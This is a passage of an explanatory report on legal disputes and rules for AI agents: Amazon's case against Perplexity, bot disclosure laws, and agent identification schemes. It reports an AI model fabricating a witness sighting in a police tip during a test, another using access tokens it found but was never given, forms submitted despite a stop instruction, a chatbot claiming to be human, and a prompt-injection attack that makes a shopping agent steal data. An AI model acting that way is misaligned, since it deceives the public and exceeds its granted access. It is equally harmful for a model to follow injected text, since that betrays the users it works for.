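They did not decide whether Amazon could bring tort claims, which are civil claims for wrongs other than breach of contract. Wilson Sonsini lists some possible claims, including trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's belongings, in this case servers. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

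A different agent design could also change the answer. Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for liability where an agent has more autonomy, where its maker exercises more control over it, or where the maker's servers contact the website directly. More autonomy for the agent and more control by its maker both weaken the claim that the user is the one visiting. Suppose the member had told an agent months ago to keep his workshop stocked, and it opened an Amazon account and bought a drill he had never thought of. He would hardly have visited Amazon in any ordinary sense. If the agent is only a tool, a court looking for the person who visited would have to choose between him and the company that made it.

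### Objections to the ruling

Amazon's main argument on appeal was that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant inside customers' password-protected accounts. It compared Perplexity's users to intermediaries between the two companies, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. On this view, sending the instructions through a customer's laptop makes no important difference. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, similarly argued in a brief that the panel had not credited the evidence of Perplexity's control. The group also argued that the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does.

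The objection is more persuasive about who made the choices than as a reading of a law against entering computers. Someone who guides a thief through a building by phone has not entered it, though the law can hold that person responsible in other ways. The panel left Amazon's other claims alone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the result correct both legally and technically, because users operate the tool. McCarthy, a critic of Chesney's decision, was also pleased, but warned that Perplexity might still face legal trouble.

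Amazon's security argument is harder to dismiss. The company's letter cited reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an AI mistakes for instructions. In one such attack, called CometJacking, a single click could make the Assistant steal data. An Assistant under attack would be acting on choices that neither the shopper nor Perplexity had made. Treating the shopper as the visitor would then not reliably show who was in control, even though the requests still came from the shopper's laptop.

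Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article on his blog, is more worried about future cases. He thinks the opinion invites courts to examine exactly what an agent's maker does to help users, and that the maker becomes the legally relevant actor at some "undefined and currently invisible line". He expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

Goldman compares the case to two older ones. In the Cablevision case, a company offered remote video recording, and the court held that the users made the copies because they pressed the button. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), as Goldman understands the murky facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software to buy scarce tickets quickly and helped them by routing their requests through many internet addresses, which made the requests harder to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG. Perplexity resembles Cablevision because its customers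 start each task, but like RMG, it kept helping customers after giving them the software. Goldman wonders whether Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers, or whether Amazon should win on some other legal theory.

The judges had to name one visitor, whereas participants in the blame experiments could divide responsibility. When the user chose only the goal, as a Comet shopper does, and the AI chose the method, Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed both but blamed the AI more. Other readers blamed a robot more when they learned that it was autonomous. Under the judges' approach, the Assistant's abilities don't matter because a tool cannot break this law. These results are compatible, since the judges decided who had accessed the website, while participants assigned blame for crimes. SCC Online reports that the judges also expected shoppers who got a poor result to hold the Assistant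 responsible, since they had chosen to use it. That is plausible, but none of the experiments included a store that people could blame instead. The experiments also didn't tell participants which computer had sent a request, so it is unknown whether the fact that decided the case would matter to ordinary observers.

### Amazon turns to its terms of service

On August 18, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. Amazon argued in its petition, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which AI agents may enter their systems. The court refused on September 10.

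On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could be important because the panel's answer depended on what those servers do. If Amazon proved that the servers had contacted its store directly, the main reason for treating the shopper as the only visitor would be gone.

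Amazon had meanwhile started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and seems to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant cannot see people's passwords or payment methods. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

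If customers are the ones who visit Amazon, they may also be the ones breaching its contract terms, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against them. He sees no easy answer. If websites could enforce any condition they liked, people might face serious liability for an ordinary visit because they hadn't checked what the site allowed. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and website owners need some power to keep out hostile programs. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon that weekend saw a popup stating that an unauthorized agent's continued access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

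## Laws that require bots to say what they are

Amazon wanted shopping agents to identify themselves to its website. Most disclosure laws instead protect people who talk to a bot and may take it for a human. These laws define a bot in different ways, so they differ in how they treat accounts that a person and an AI run together.

### California's bot law of 2018

California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in force since July 1, 2019, defines a bot as an automated online account for which "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are "not the result of a person". Whether an account is a bot therefore depends on who or what controls it.

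Running an unlabeled bot is usually legal. California's law applies only when someone uses a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity, with the purpose of deceiving them about the content of the communication in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable under it.

Suppose a bot poses as a human sales clerk and tells Dana that a broken drill works. Its owner breaks the law if he meant to deceive her about both the bot's identity and the drill. If the drill does work, he has arguably deceived her only about the bot's identity, so he may not have broken the law. The law does not cover a bot that merely insults her. It would not have covered MJ Rathbun's article either, even if the agent had posed as a human, because the article was not meant to sell anything or win votes.

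The definition is also flawed because the law counts companies as persons. Read literally, it would never cover a company's chatbot, because the chatbot's posts result from the company. A court would presumably take "person" to mean a human here.

California's bot law specifies no penalties, as the lawyers' association ABTL (2019) noted. It also does not let deceived people sue under it, though Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs might try to use the state's unfair competition law instead. After seven years, there seem to be no reported fines or judgments.

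A 2025 California bill would have dropped the requirement of intent. It would have required any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human to say at first contact that it was a bot, and to answer truthfully when asked if it was one, with a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) illustrates the need for truthful answers with an example from the magazine WIRED. Meta had labeled its chatbot Max, loosely based on the chef Roy Choi, as AI. When WIRED asked Max if it was an AI, it replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2, but a committee held it back on August 29, 2025, according to the status record for the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025). The legislative session has since ended.

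### Companion chatbots in twelve states

Legislators have agreed more readily on companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve states with laws on these chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Tobey, Carr and Atleson expect the other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, to take effect in 2027. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026) gives an earlier date for Connecticut, October 1, 2026.

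These laws apply to particular kinds of product. New York's law covers AI that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*. It excludes systems that a business uses only for customer service. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply more broadly, to bots that simulate human conversation, though Tobey and colleagues note that every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots for business purposes.

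All twelve laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but the trigger and timing vary:

- New York, since November 5, 2025: at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours after that, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025).
- California, since January 1, 2026: if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human, under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). Users whom the operator knows to be minors must always be told, with a reminder every three hours.
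- Hawaii, since July 14, 2026: either a permanent notice on the screen, or one at the start of each session and at least once an hour, under the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001* (2026).
- Washington, from January 1, 2027: at the start and every three hours, for every user. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, as Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, explains.

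New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. In California, an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and Washington also allows private suits. There seem to be no reported fines or judgments under the notice rules so far.

Because these laws apply to products, their requirements do not depend on who chose a given message. New York's notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human. If an employee took over the companion's side of the conversation, any notice shown during that time would be false.

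### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. A provider is a person or organization that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Unlike California's 2018 law, the rule does not depend on a sale, an election or an intent to deceive.

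The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the rule, though only the EU's Court of Justice can do so with authority. Under the guidelines, people must learn that they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction at the latest. A sentence in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark, or the word "assistant" alone is not enough. "AI assistant", the label on the account that answered Dana, would probably be enough. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about what it is.

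AI agents must also disclose the person on whose behalf they are acting. A working disclosure would have given Scott Shambaugh the name he wanted. But the duty falls on the provider, so a private person who uses someone else's agent has no duty under this paragraph.

Providers may skip the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. It covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, but not a customer-service chatbot that people might take for a human. Judges in Jones and Bergen's test often mistook a chatbot for the human, so few fluent chatbots open to the public could rely on the exception.

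This test is harder to apply to robots. The guidelines treat visible mechanical parts as a sign that the AI is obvious, but those parts show only that a humanoid is a machine, not whether an AI or a human pilot is controlling it. Viewers of the Ghost-in-the-Loop robot could not tell which it was.

National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone may complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. No fine under Article 50 seems to have been reported in its first four months.

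### Five arrangements

The table shows how these laws apply to five ways of running an account or a robot. The entries for California's 2018 law are for an account used to try to sell something by the kind of deception the law forbids. The entries for the companion laws are for an account or robot offered as a companion.

| Arrangement | California's 2018 law | State companion laws | EU Article 50(1) |
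|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous account | Covered | Covered (in California, if it seems human or the user is a known minor) | Covered, unless the AI is obvious |
| Agent that a person prompts post by post | Unclear | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| AI drafts that a person approves | Probably not covered | Unclear | Not covered if the person properly reviews and sends them |
| Person typing behind an AI label | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
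| Robot with a hidden pilot | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, except perhaps for what an AI does |

California's 2018 law is hardest to apply to an agent that someone prompts for every post. Each post exists because a person asked for it, which suggests that it is "the result of a person", but the person may have chosen only the subject and the AI every word. The EU rule is clearer. The European Commission exempts AI replies in a conversation only if humans have properly reviewed and sent them, so the exemption does not cover someone who prompts an agent and lets it post without review. The rule still applies only if the post is part of a two-way exchange.

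The EU rule does not cover a customer-service worker who reads an AI's draft, judges it and sends it, even if the AI wrote the whole message. The rule still applies if a person merely could have stepped in. A person who speaks a chatbot's words aloud, like Corti and Gillespie's echoborgs, also seems to be exempt, because the rule does not cover AI output that reaches someone through another person. People who met an echoborg without knowing it would therefore have had no right to a notice.

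California and the EU also differ on accounts that switch between a person and an AI. California's 2018 law classifies the whole account, so an account may not count as a bot if its owner personally writes a fair share of the posts. This could have been true of many Moltbook accounts. The EU guidelines instead require disclosure for each reply that an AI generated, so the same account might need a notice on one message and not on the next.

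In the last two arrangements, the laws in the table cover at most the part of the robot's behavior that an AI controls. When the pilot does all the talking and moving, people are dealing with a human, so none of these laws apply. If AI handles the walking, as it reportedly did for Tesla's robots at the bar, the provider might have to disclose that, but a notice that mentions only the AI could mislead guests about who was talking.

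The "AI assistant" label on Dana's rude reply is false only if the member typed the reply himself, and in that case none of these laws would require him to correct the label.

### When a person passes for an AI

Bot laws seldom cover a person secretly doing what appears to be a machine's work, because legislators were worried about machines that deceive people. General laws against deception can cover it. EU consumer law bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, and the European Commission accepts in its guidelines that a service's AI functionality may be an essential characteristic that a seller must disclose before a customer signs up. A company might therefore break that law by selling a household robot as fully autonomous when a person operates it remotely. This example extends the guidelines, which discuss chatbots and similar services.

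American regulators have used securities law, which forbids companies to mislead investors, against misleading claims about AI. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto Automation had made misleading statements about an AI product that took drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the product eliminated the need for human order-taking, but most orders required human help.

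Three months later, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. Nate offered to complete online purchases automatically, much as Perplexity's Assistant does. According to the prosecutors, Saniger raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases, when contractors in the Philippines were completing them by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero.

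Both cases protected investors. If a shopper thought an AI was handling her order but a stranger abroad was reading her details, she would need a different claim, perhaps under privacy or consumer law. Someone who bought nothing and only talked to a person they took for a machine may have no claim.

### What disclosure does to cooperation and sales

In two experiments from 2019, bots lost much of their effectiveness when people knew they were bots. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had people play many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Participants played with either a human or a bot, and the researchers told them the truth or lied about which it was. This separated the effect of the partner's behavior from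 the effect of what people believed the partner was.

Bots that people took for humans were better than real humans at getting their partners to cooperate. When people knew they were playing a bot, that advantage disappeared. Playing more rounds with a cooperative bot did not overcome people's initial bias against bots.

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that did not reveal itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said it was a bot before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

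The loss was smaller among customers who had used AI before, so the effect might be weaker if the experiment were repeated today. Disclosing later in the call also reduced the loss, but a company could not do this under Article 50, which requires the notice by the first interaction.

### Empathy, trust and persuasion

People value the same words of emotional support more when they are told a human wrote them. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li, Zimmerman and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described emotional situations and received replies written by an AI, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written the reply. People rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling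 and care. That makes sense, because a claim to share someone's sadness means less if the writer does not feel it.

Some participants who had been told that a human wrote the reply believed, without any prompting, that AI had helped. They too found the reply less empathic and supportive. The researchers did not assign these suspicions at random, so people who were already disappointed by a reply may have been quicker to suspect AI.

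An earlier experiment suggests that suspicion of AI writing lowers trust most when people expect a mix of human and AI authors. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French, Ma and colleagues (2019) showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts. Participants who believed that all the profiles had the same kind of author, human or AI, trusted the hosts about equally. Those who believed the profiles were a mix distrusted the hosts whose profiles they thought were AI-written. Disclosure laws that cover only some bots may create the same situation, because readers would have to guess whether each unlabeled message came from a person or a bot.

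People who disclose that they used AI in their own work are also trusted less than those who do not mention it, according to thirteen experiments on professors, managers, analysts, designers and others in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025). This held whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. Disclosure also reduced trust among people with favorable views of technology, but by a smaller amount.

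Labels seem to matter much less for arguments than for comfort. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an AI expert had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. Readers can weigh an argument's reasons without caring who wrote it, whereas comfort depends on who is offering it.

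A label can also fail because people do not absorb it, which may be why Nakajima's labels on robot videos helped viewers so little. This result may not apply to chatbots, because a short notice at the top of a chat may be easier to spot than text beside a video.

### The case for disclosure

Supporters of disclosure laws appeal first to consent. The legislator who introduced California's 2025 bill argued that people have a right to know who or what they are interacting with online. Rubin and colleagues' results give this argument some support, because their participants consistently chose a human over an AI when they wanted emotional engagement. People who don't know they are talking to a chatbot can't make that choice, and they may also confide too much or trust bad advice.

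Disclosure can help with accountability too. If Dana knows that an AI wrote the reply, she can ask who set it up instead of assuming that the member wrote the insult personally. But the American laws mostly require only a statement that she is talking to an AI, which doesn't tell her whom to ask. The EU requirement that agents disclose whom they act for would help more, if providers can make the information reliable. That information would also need to be verified, a problem that also arises when agents visit websites.

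Schilke and Reimann's results imply that people keep more trust by hiding their AI use than by disclosing it when the risk of exposure is low enough, which is a reason not to leave disclosure voluntary. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in someone by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 20. Staying silent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. These numbers are only illustrative, but people often do little better than guessing when they try to tell an AI from a human, so the chance of exposure by an ordinary reader is probably small. A law can make exposure more likely and its consequences worse, but only if somebody enforces it.

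### The case against, and some replies

The 2019 experiments support the objection that disclosure destroys something useful. People who knew that their partner was a bot cooperated less and lost the gains from cooperating. A lonely person may likewise get less comfort from a reply labeled as AI, even if the words are good. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human ones did, but that labeling them as AI reduced this benefit.

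One reply is that a benefit that comes from deceiving people about something they care about is a poor reason to keep deceiving them. This reply is stronger for companionship than for the prisoner's dilemma, where the bot's partners would have gained money from the deception and lost very little. In the sales experiment, disclosure lost the company sales, but whether customers lost anything depends on whether the product was good for them. Prejudice against AI may also fade as people use it more, and hidden bots would not speed that up.

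Regulators also worry that people ignore labels. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see all the time. It therefore considers one prominent notice enough in most cases, and expects reminders mainly in riskier ones, such as companion chatbots, health advice and conversations with children. New York and Washington instead require a reminder every three hours in companion chats. There is little evidence on which schedule works better. A duty to answer truthfully when asked avoids banner blindness because the answer comes when someone wants it, but it could not replace a notice, since people often don't ask.

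In the United States, the most serious legal objection is based on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) summarizes a letter in which the EFF, a digital rights group, argued that a rule for all bots, rather than only malicious or deceptive ones, serves no significant interest and violates the Constitution. The EFF pointed out that some chatbots deliver answers that people wrote in advance, so regulating those bots also regulates the writers' speech.

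The committee replied that courts judge disclosure requirements more leniently than other restrictions on speech, and that the bill would leave bots free to discuss anything. It also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI makes more of the choices itself.

The committee conceded that some cases in between are hard. It cited the law professor Eugene Volokh and his co-authors, who argue that people who carefully shape an AI's output to express their own views may be using it as a conduit for their ideas. The bill's author had agreed to exempt bots under some form of human oversight, which would have protected most such people. But outsiders rarely see that oversight. An owner who reads every draft and one who clicks "approve" without looking would send the same messages, so a prosecutor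 would need the owner's records, or the owner's word, to tell them apart.

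## Identifying AI agents and the people behind them

Disclosure laws help people who are talking to a bot, but AI agents also fill in forms on websites, where nobody may be present to read a notice. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and named a street from the case page. The model had not seen anyone, and the website contained no description to match.

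### A tip that nobody read

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) explains that Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic chose this setup, but no person asked for a false tip, and the model chose the task and the words.

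The tip asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank. That is odd, though a nervous witness might do the same, and nothing in the text pointed to an AI. The notification email went to spam, so the tip never reached the police center that vets such information. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that no person at the department reviewed it.

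Anthropic found the tip on September 28, while going through old test records, and shut down the test. It alerted the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), although Anthropic's own report gives the date as October 8. By the police's dates, Anthropic alerted them 81 days after the tip and nine days after finding it. The company says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

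The police criticized the company and called on technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They could easily tell whom to criticize because Anthropic had built the model, run the test and reported the result. If a stranger had run the same test from a laptop, the police would probably never have learned that an AI wrote the tip or whose AI it was.

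Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact". That is true of the tip, but Novaknown objects that this was because a spam filter in Philadelphia caught it. Another police department's software might have passed the tip to a detective.

### Signing a web request

An agent identifier is machine-readable information that shows a website that a visitor is an AI agent and, in some schemes, who is responsible for it. Website operators might also want to know which AI system it is. The user-agent string, the text that identifies a browser to a website, is unreliable for all these purposes because anyone can fake it. Engineers and researchers have proposed methods that are harder to fake.

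Suppose the member's AI agent visits the tool library's website to extend his loan of the drill. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard from engineers at companies including Cloudflare and Google, would let the company that runs the agent sign the visit:

1. The company creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, the company's software adds a few lines to the request. They indicate where to find the public key, which website the request is for and when the signature expires. The last line is the signature, which the software computes from the others with the private key.
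3. The library's website, or a security company working for it, fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if someone signed with a different key or changed any of the signed lines.
4. The website then decides whether to admit the agent, limit it or turn it away.

A copied signature does not work on a different website, or on the same one after it expires. The lines that must be signed do not include what the agent types into a form, but the sender can choose to sign that too.

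A valid signature shows that the request came from whoever holds the company's key. If the company uses that key only for its agents, the website can conclude that an AI agent sent the request. A missing signature doesn't show whether a person or an agent sent it, because ordinary browsers don't sign requests and neither do agents whose makers prefer to stay hidden.

Signing is also harder when the agent runs on the customer's own computer, as Perplexity's Comet does. If Perplexity put the same private key in every copy of the browser, someone would soon extract it. Perplexity's servers could instead sign each request before the customer's computer sent it, but then the company would be vouching for every click.

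### Identifying the system and the instance

Knowing which company sent an agent is often not enough to investigate what the agent did, because one company may be running millions of them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) therefore proposes identifiers for instances, such as one particular chat session with an AI model. The paper compares this to aviation, where an investigator may need to know about one particular Boeing 747 as well as about the model in general.

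In one scheme, the company that offers an AI system gives each instance an identifier when it starts. The identifier accompanies the instance when it deals with others, who can use the identifier to look up information such as which system they are dealing with, what safety certifications it has and whom to contact if something goes wrong. After an incident, the company can use the identifier to find that instance's records.

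If the member's agent sent Dana forty requests in an hour, she could report its identifier, and the company could stop that instance without affecting anyone else's. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most worthwhile where AI systems can have large effects, for example by moving money or contacting people. They also see risks, including to users' privacy, because records of what an instance did often show what its user wanted. A person who runs a freely downloadable model at home could omit the identifier.

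### Linking an agent to a person

Neither method tells Dana that the agent acts for the member. South and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), propose a credential for this. It builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "Sign in with Google" buttons, and uses three digitally signed records:

1. An identity provider, such as the company that runs the member's email account, issues a record of who he is.
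2. A second record describes the agent and gives it an identifier.
3. The member approves a delegation record, which connects the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. His might allow the agent to renew loans at this library until Friday.

The library's website checks the signatures, the expiry date and the permission before it renews the loan. If the agent tries to cancel the borrower's membership, the website can refuse. If the agent does damage within its permissions, Dana can identify the person behind it.

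South and colleagues also propose translating instructions in ordinary language into fixed rules that software can enforce. In the Philadelphia incident, Claude had to decide what "destructive" meant, and it submitted a false sighting in a murder case. A rule blocking all form submissions would not have required Claude to make that judgment.

### Proving that a person exists

Sometimes a website needs to confirm only that a user is a real person, without learning their name. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler and colleagues propose a way to prove this anonymously. An issuer, perhaps a government office, first checks that an applicant is a person who does not already have a credential, for instance by meeting them. The person stores the credential on a phone. When a website asks for it, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the phone holds a valid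 credential without revealing which one. The website also receives a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit but differs from the person's pseudonyms on other sites.

The library could limit each person to one account without learning anyone's name, and the issuer would not learn that the person had visited. The scheme relies on AI being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography.

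However, the proof shows only that someone presented a credential that an issuer once gave to a person. That person could give it to an AI agent or sell it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people may steal or transfer credentials, and they see a use in letting a person vouch anonymously for an agent. In that case, the credential would accompany actions the AI chose.

### Standards and adoption

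Signed requests have advanced furthest. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024 and formed a working group in 2025 to adapt it for bots. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare checks signatures for the websites it protects. Visa based a 2025 scheme for shopping agents on the same method. Amazon, which asked Perplexity to identify its agent, has added signing to the browser its cloud division offers to agent developers.

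Delegation credentials work best inside a single organization. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, concluded in a 2025 paper that existing login standards can handle an agent that uses one company's tools but not yet one that moves between organizations or passes work to other agents. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on how organizations should identify agents and control what they may do.

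No widely used public system seems to give every AI instance its own identifier. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issues the best-known credential of the kind Adler and colleagues describe. A person receives it after a device photographs their eyes.

Few agents therefore carry identification that a police tip form could check. Makers also have a reason not to identify their agents, because a website can use the identification to block them, as Perplexity expected Amazon to do. Identification will probably spread faster where websites offer something in return, such as access that unidentified bots don't get.

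### What the police could have learned

Each method would have told the Philadelphia police something different, if both sides had been using it:

| Method | What the police could have learned | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Signed request | Anthropic's software sent the tip | Anthropic signs its test traffic, and the tip site checks signatures |
| Instance identifier | Which model and which test run | Anthropic attaches the identifier and keeps the records |
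| Delegation credential | Who authorized the agent, and to do what | Anthropic names someone and sets permissions |
| Personhood credential | No person had vouched for the sender | The form demands a credential from every witness |

A signature would have made the most difference, because the website could have refused the form at once. If the website had accepted the tip and only stored the signature, the result might have been the same, since nobody read the tip. But once the police found the tip, they could have contacted Anthropic without waiting for the company to come forward. With an instance identifier, Anthropic could then have found the right test run immediately.

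Identifiers would also help connect incidents that look unrelated. Novaknown, drawing on other outlets' reports, says that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had no reason to think the strange application they received in May came from a test. If it had carried a signature, they could have asked Anthropic about it then, before the other 19 and the police tip.

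All of this assumes that Anthropic would have attached identifiers to a test that it did not expect to contact the police. An honest company might routinely attach them to all its traffic, but someone trying to mislead detectives would not.

### Who chose the act

Suppose the tool library uses all of these methods. The member asks his agent to extend the loan by a week, and the agent requests a month. The signature is valid, the instance identifier is genuine, and the delegation record shows that he allowed the agent to renew loans. Dana cannot tell from these checks whether the member or the agent chose a month. If he had limited the permission to one week, the website would have refused the request, but the permission still would not show whether he had chosen a request that fell within the limit.

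A valid credential can also be used without its owner's knowledge, as could have happened with the keys exposed in the Moltbook breach. Bot Mutiny describes a case from Anthropic's report in which Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map. Access tokens are codes that open a system to whoever presents them, and these worked even though nobody had given them to Claude for that purpose.

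A person can also act under an agent's identity. ChatGPT agent lets users take over its browser, for example to log in to an account. If the browser keeps signing requests while the user controls it, a website will attribute the user's clicks to the agent.

A delegation credential would have given Scott Shambaugh the name of MJ Rathbun's operator. He still would not have known whether the operator ordered the article, but he or a court would have known whom to ask for the agent's records.

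Anthropic had such records for the police tip. After reading them, the company concluded that Claude was probably just making up sample text to complete its exercise and had no intention of deceiving the police. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times Claude submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. A website would receive the same submission whether the model had disregarded the instruction or misunderstood the button.

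Outsiders have to trust a company's reading of its own records, and the company has an interest in how the incident looks. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

Some lawmakers want to make identification compulsory. US Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915) on July 23, 2026. *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026) explains that the bill defines a bot as almost any software that accesses a website, expressly including AI agents. A stealth bot is one that has not disclosed its identity and purpose beforehand, for example because its user-agent string is inaccurate. The disclosure must include what the operator plans to do with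 the website's content, such as train an AI model on it.

The bill contains two prohibitions:

- No one may deploy or direct a stealth bot, or cause someone else to deploy one, in a way that is reasonably likely to "damage, impair, or burden" a website's technical or commercial operation.
- No one may intentionally disguise a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI model or service.

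The prohibition on disguise applies even when harm is unlikely, so it may be the more important one for AI agents that browse on someone's behalf. An agent that posed as an ordinary Chrome user could break it without slowing the website. Amazon accused Comet of much the same thing, although Perplexity could answer that a human user was present and had sent the agent.

The Philadelphia tip would probably fall outside both prohibitions. One short form hardly burdens a police website, and Anthropic does not appear to have intended its test to pass for a witness. The model's words did present it as a witness, but the bill regulates what a person does, and no person chose those words.

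The House sent the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce, and Brown found no further action by September 23. Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján had introduced a Senate version by late November. Neither chamber seems to have voted, and both bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

New York's legislature has gone further. It passed a Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act on June 5, and on October 13 the bill was still awaiting the governor's signature, according to Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) in *Web Scraping Digest*. The bill would protect only news sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in the state. Bots that visit them would have to name their software, the company behind it and every possible use of the content. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation. Martinez and colleagues doubt that so much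 information can fit in a user-agent string, as the bill seems to require.

The New York bill would also help news publishers learn who is behind a hidden bot. They could use a subpoena, a legal demand for information, to make a service provider identify a suspected violator before any lawsuit begins. Martinez and colleagues point out that the bill does not appear to restrict what publishers then do with the name.

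### Reasons to require identification

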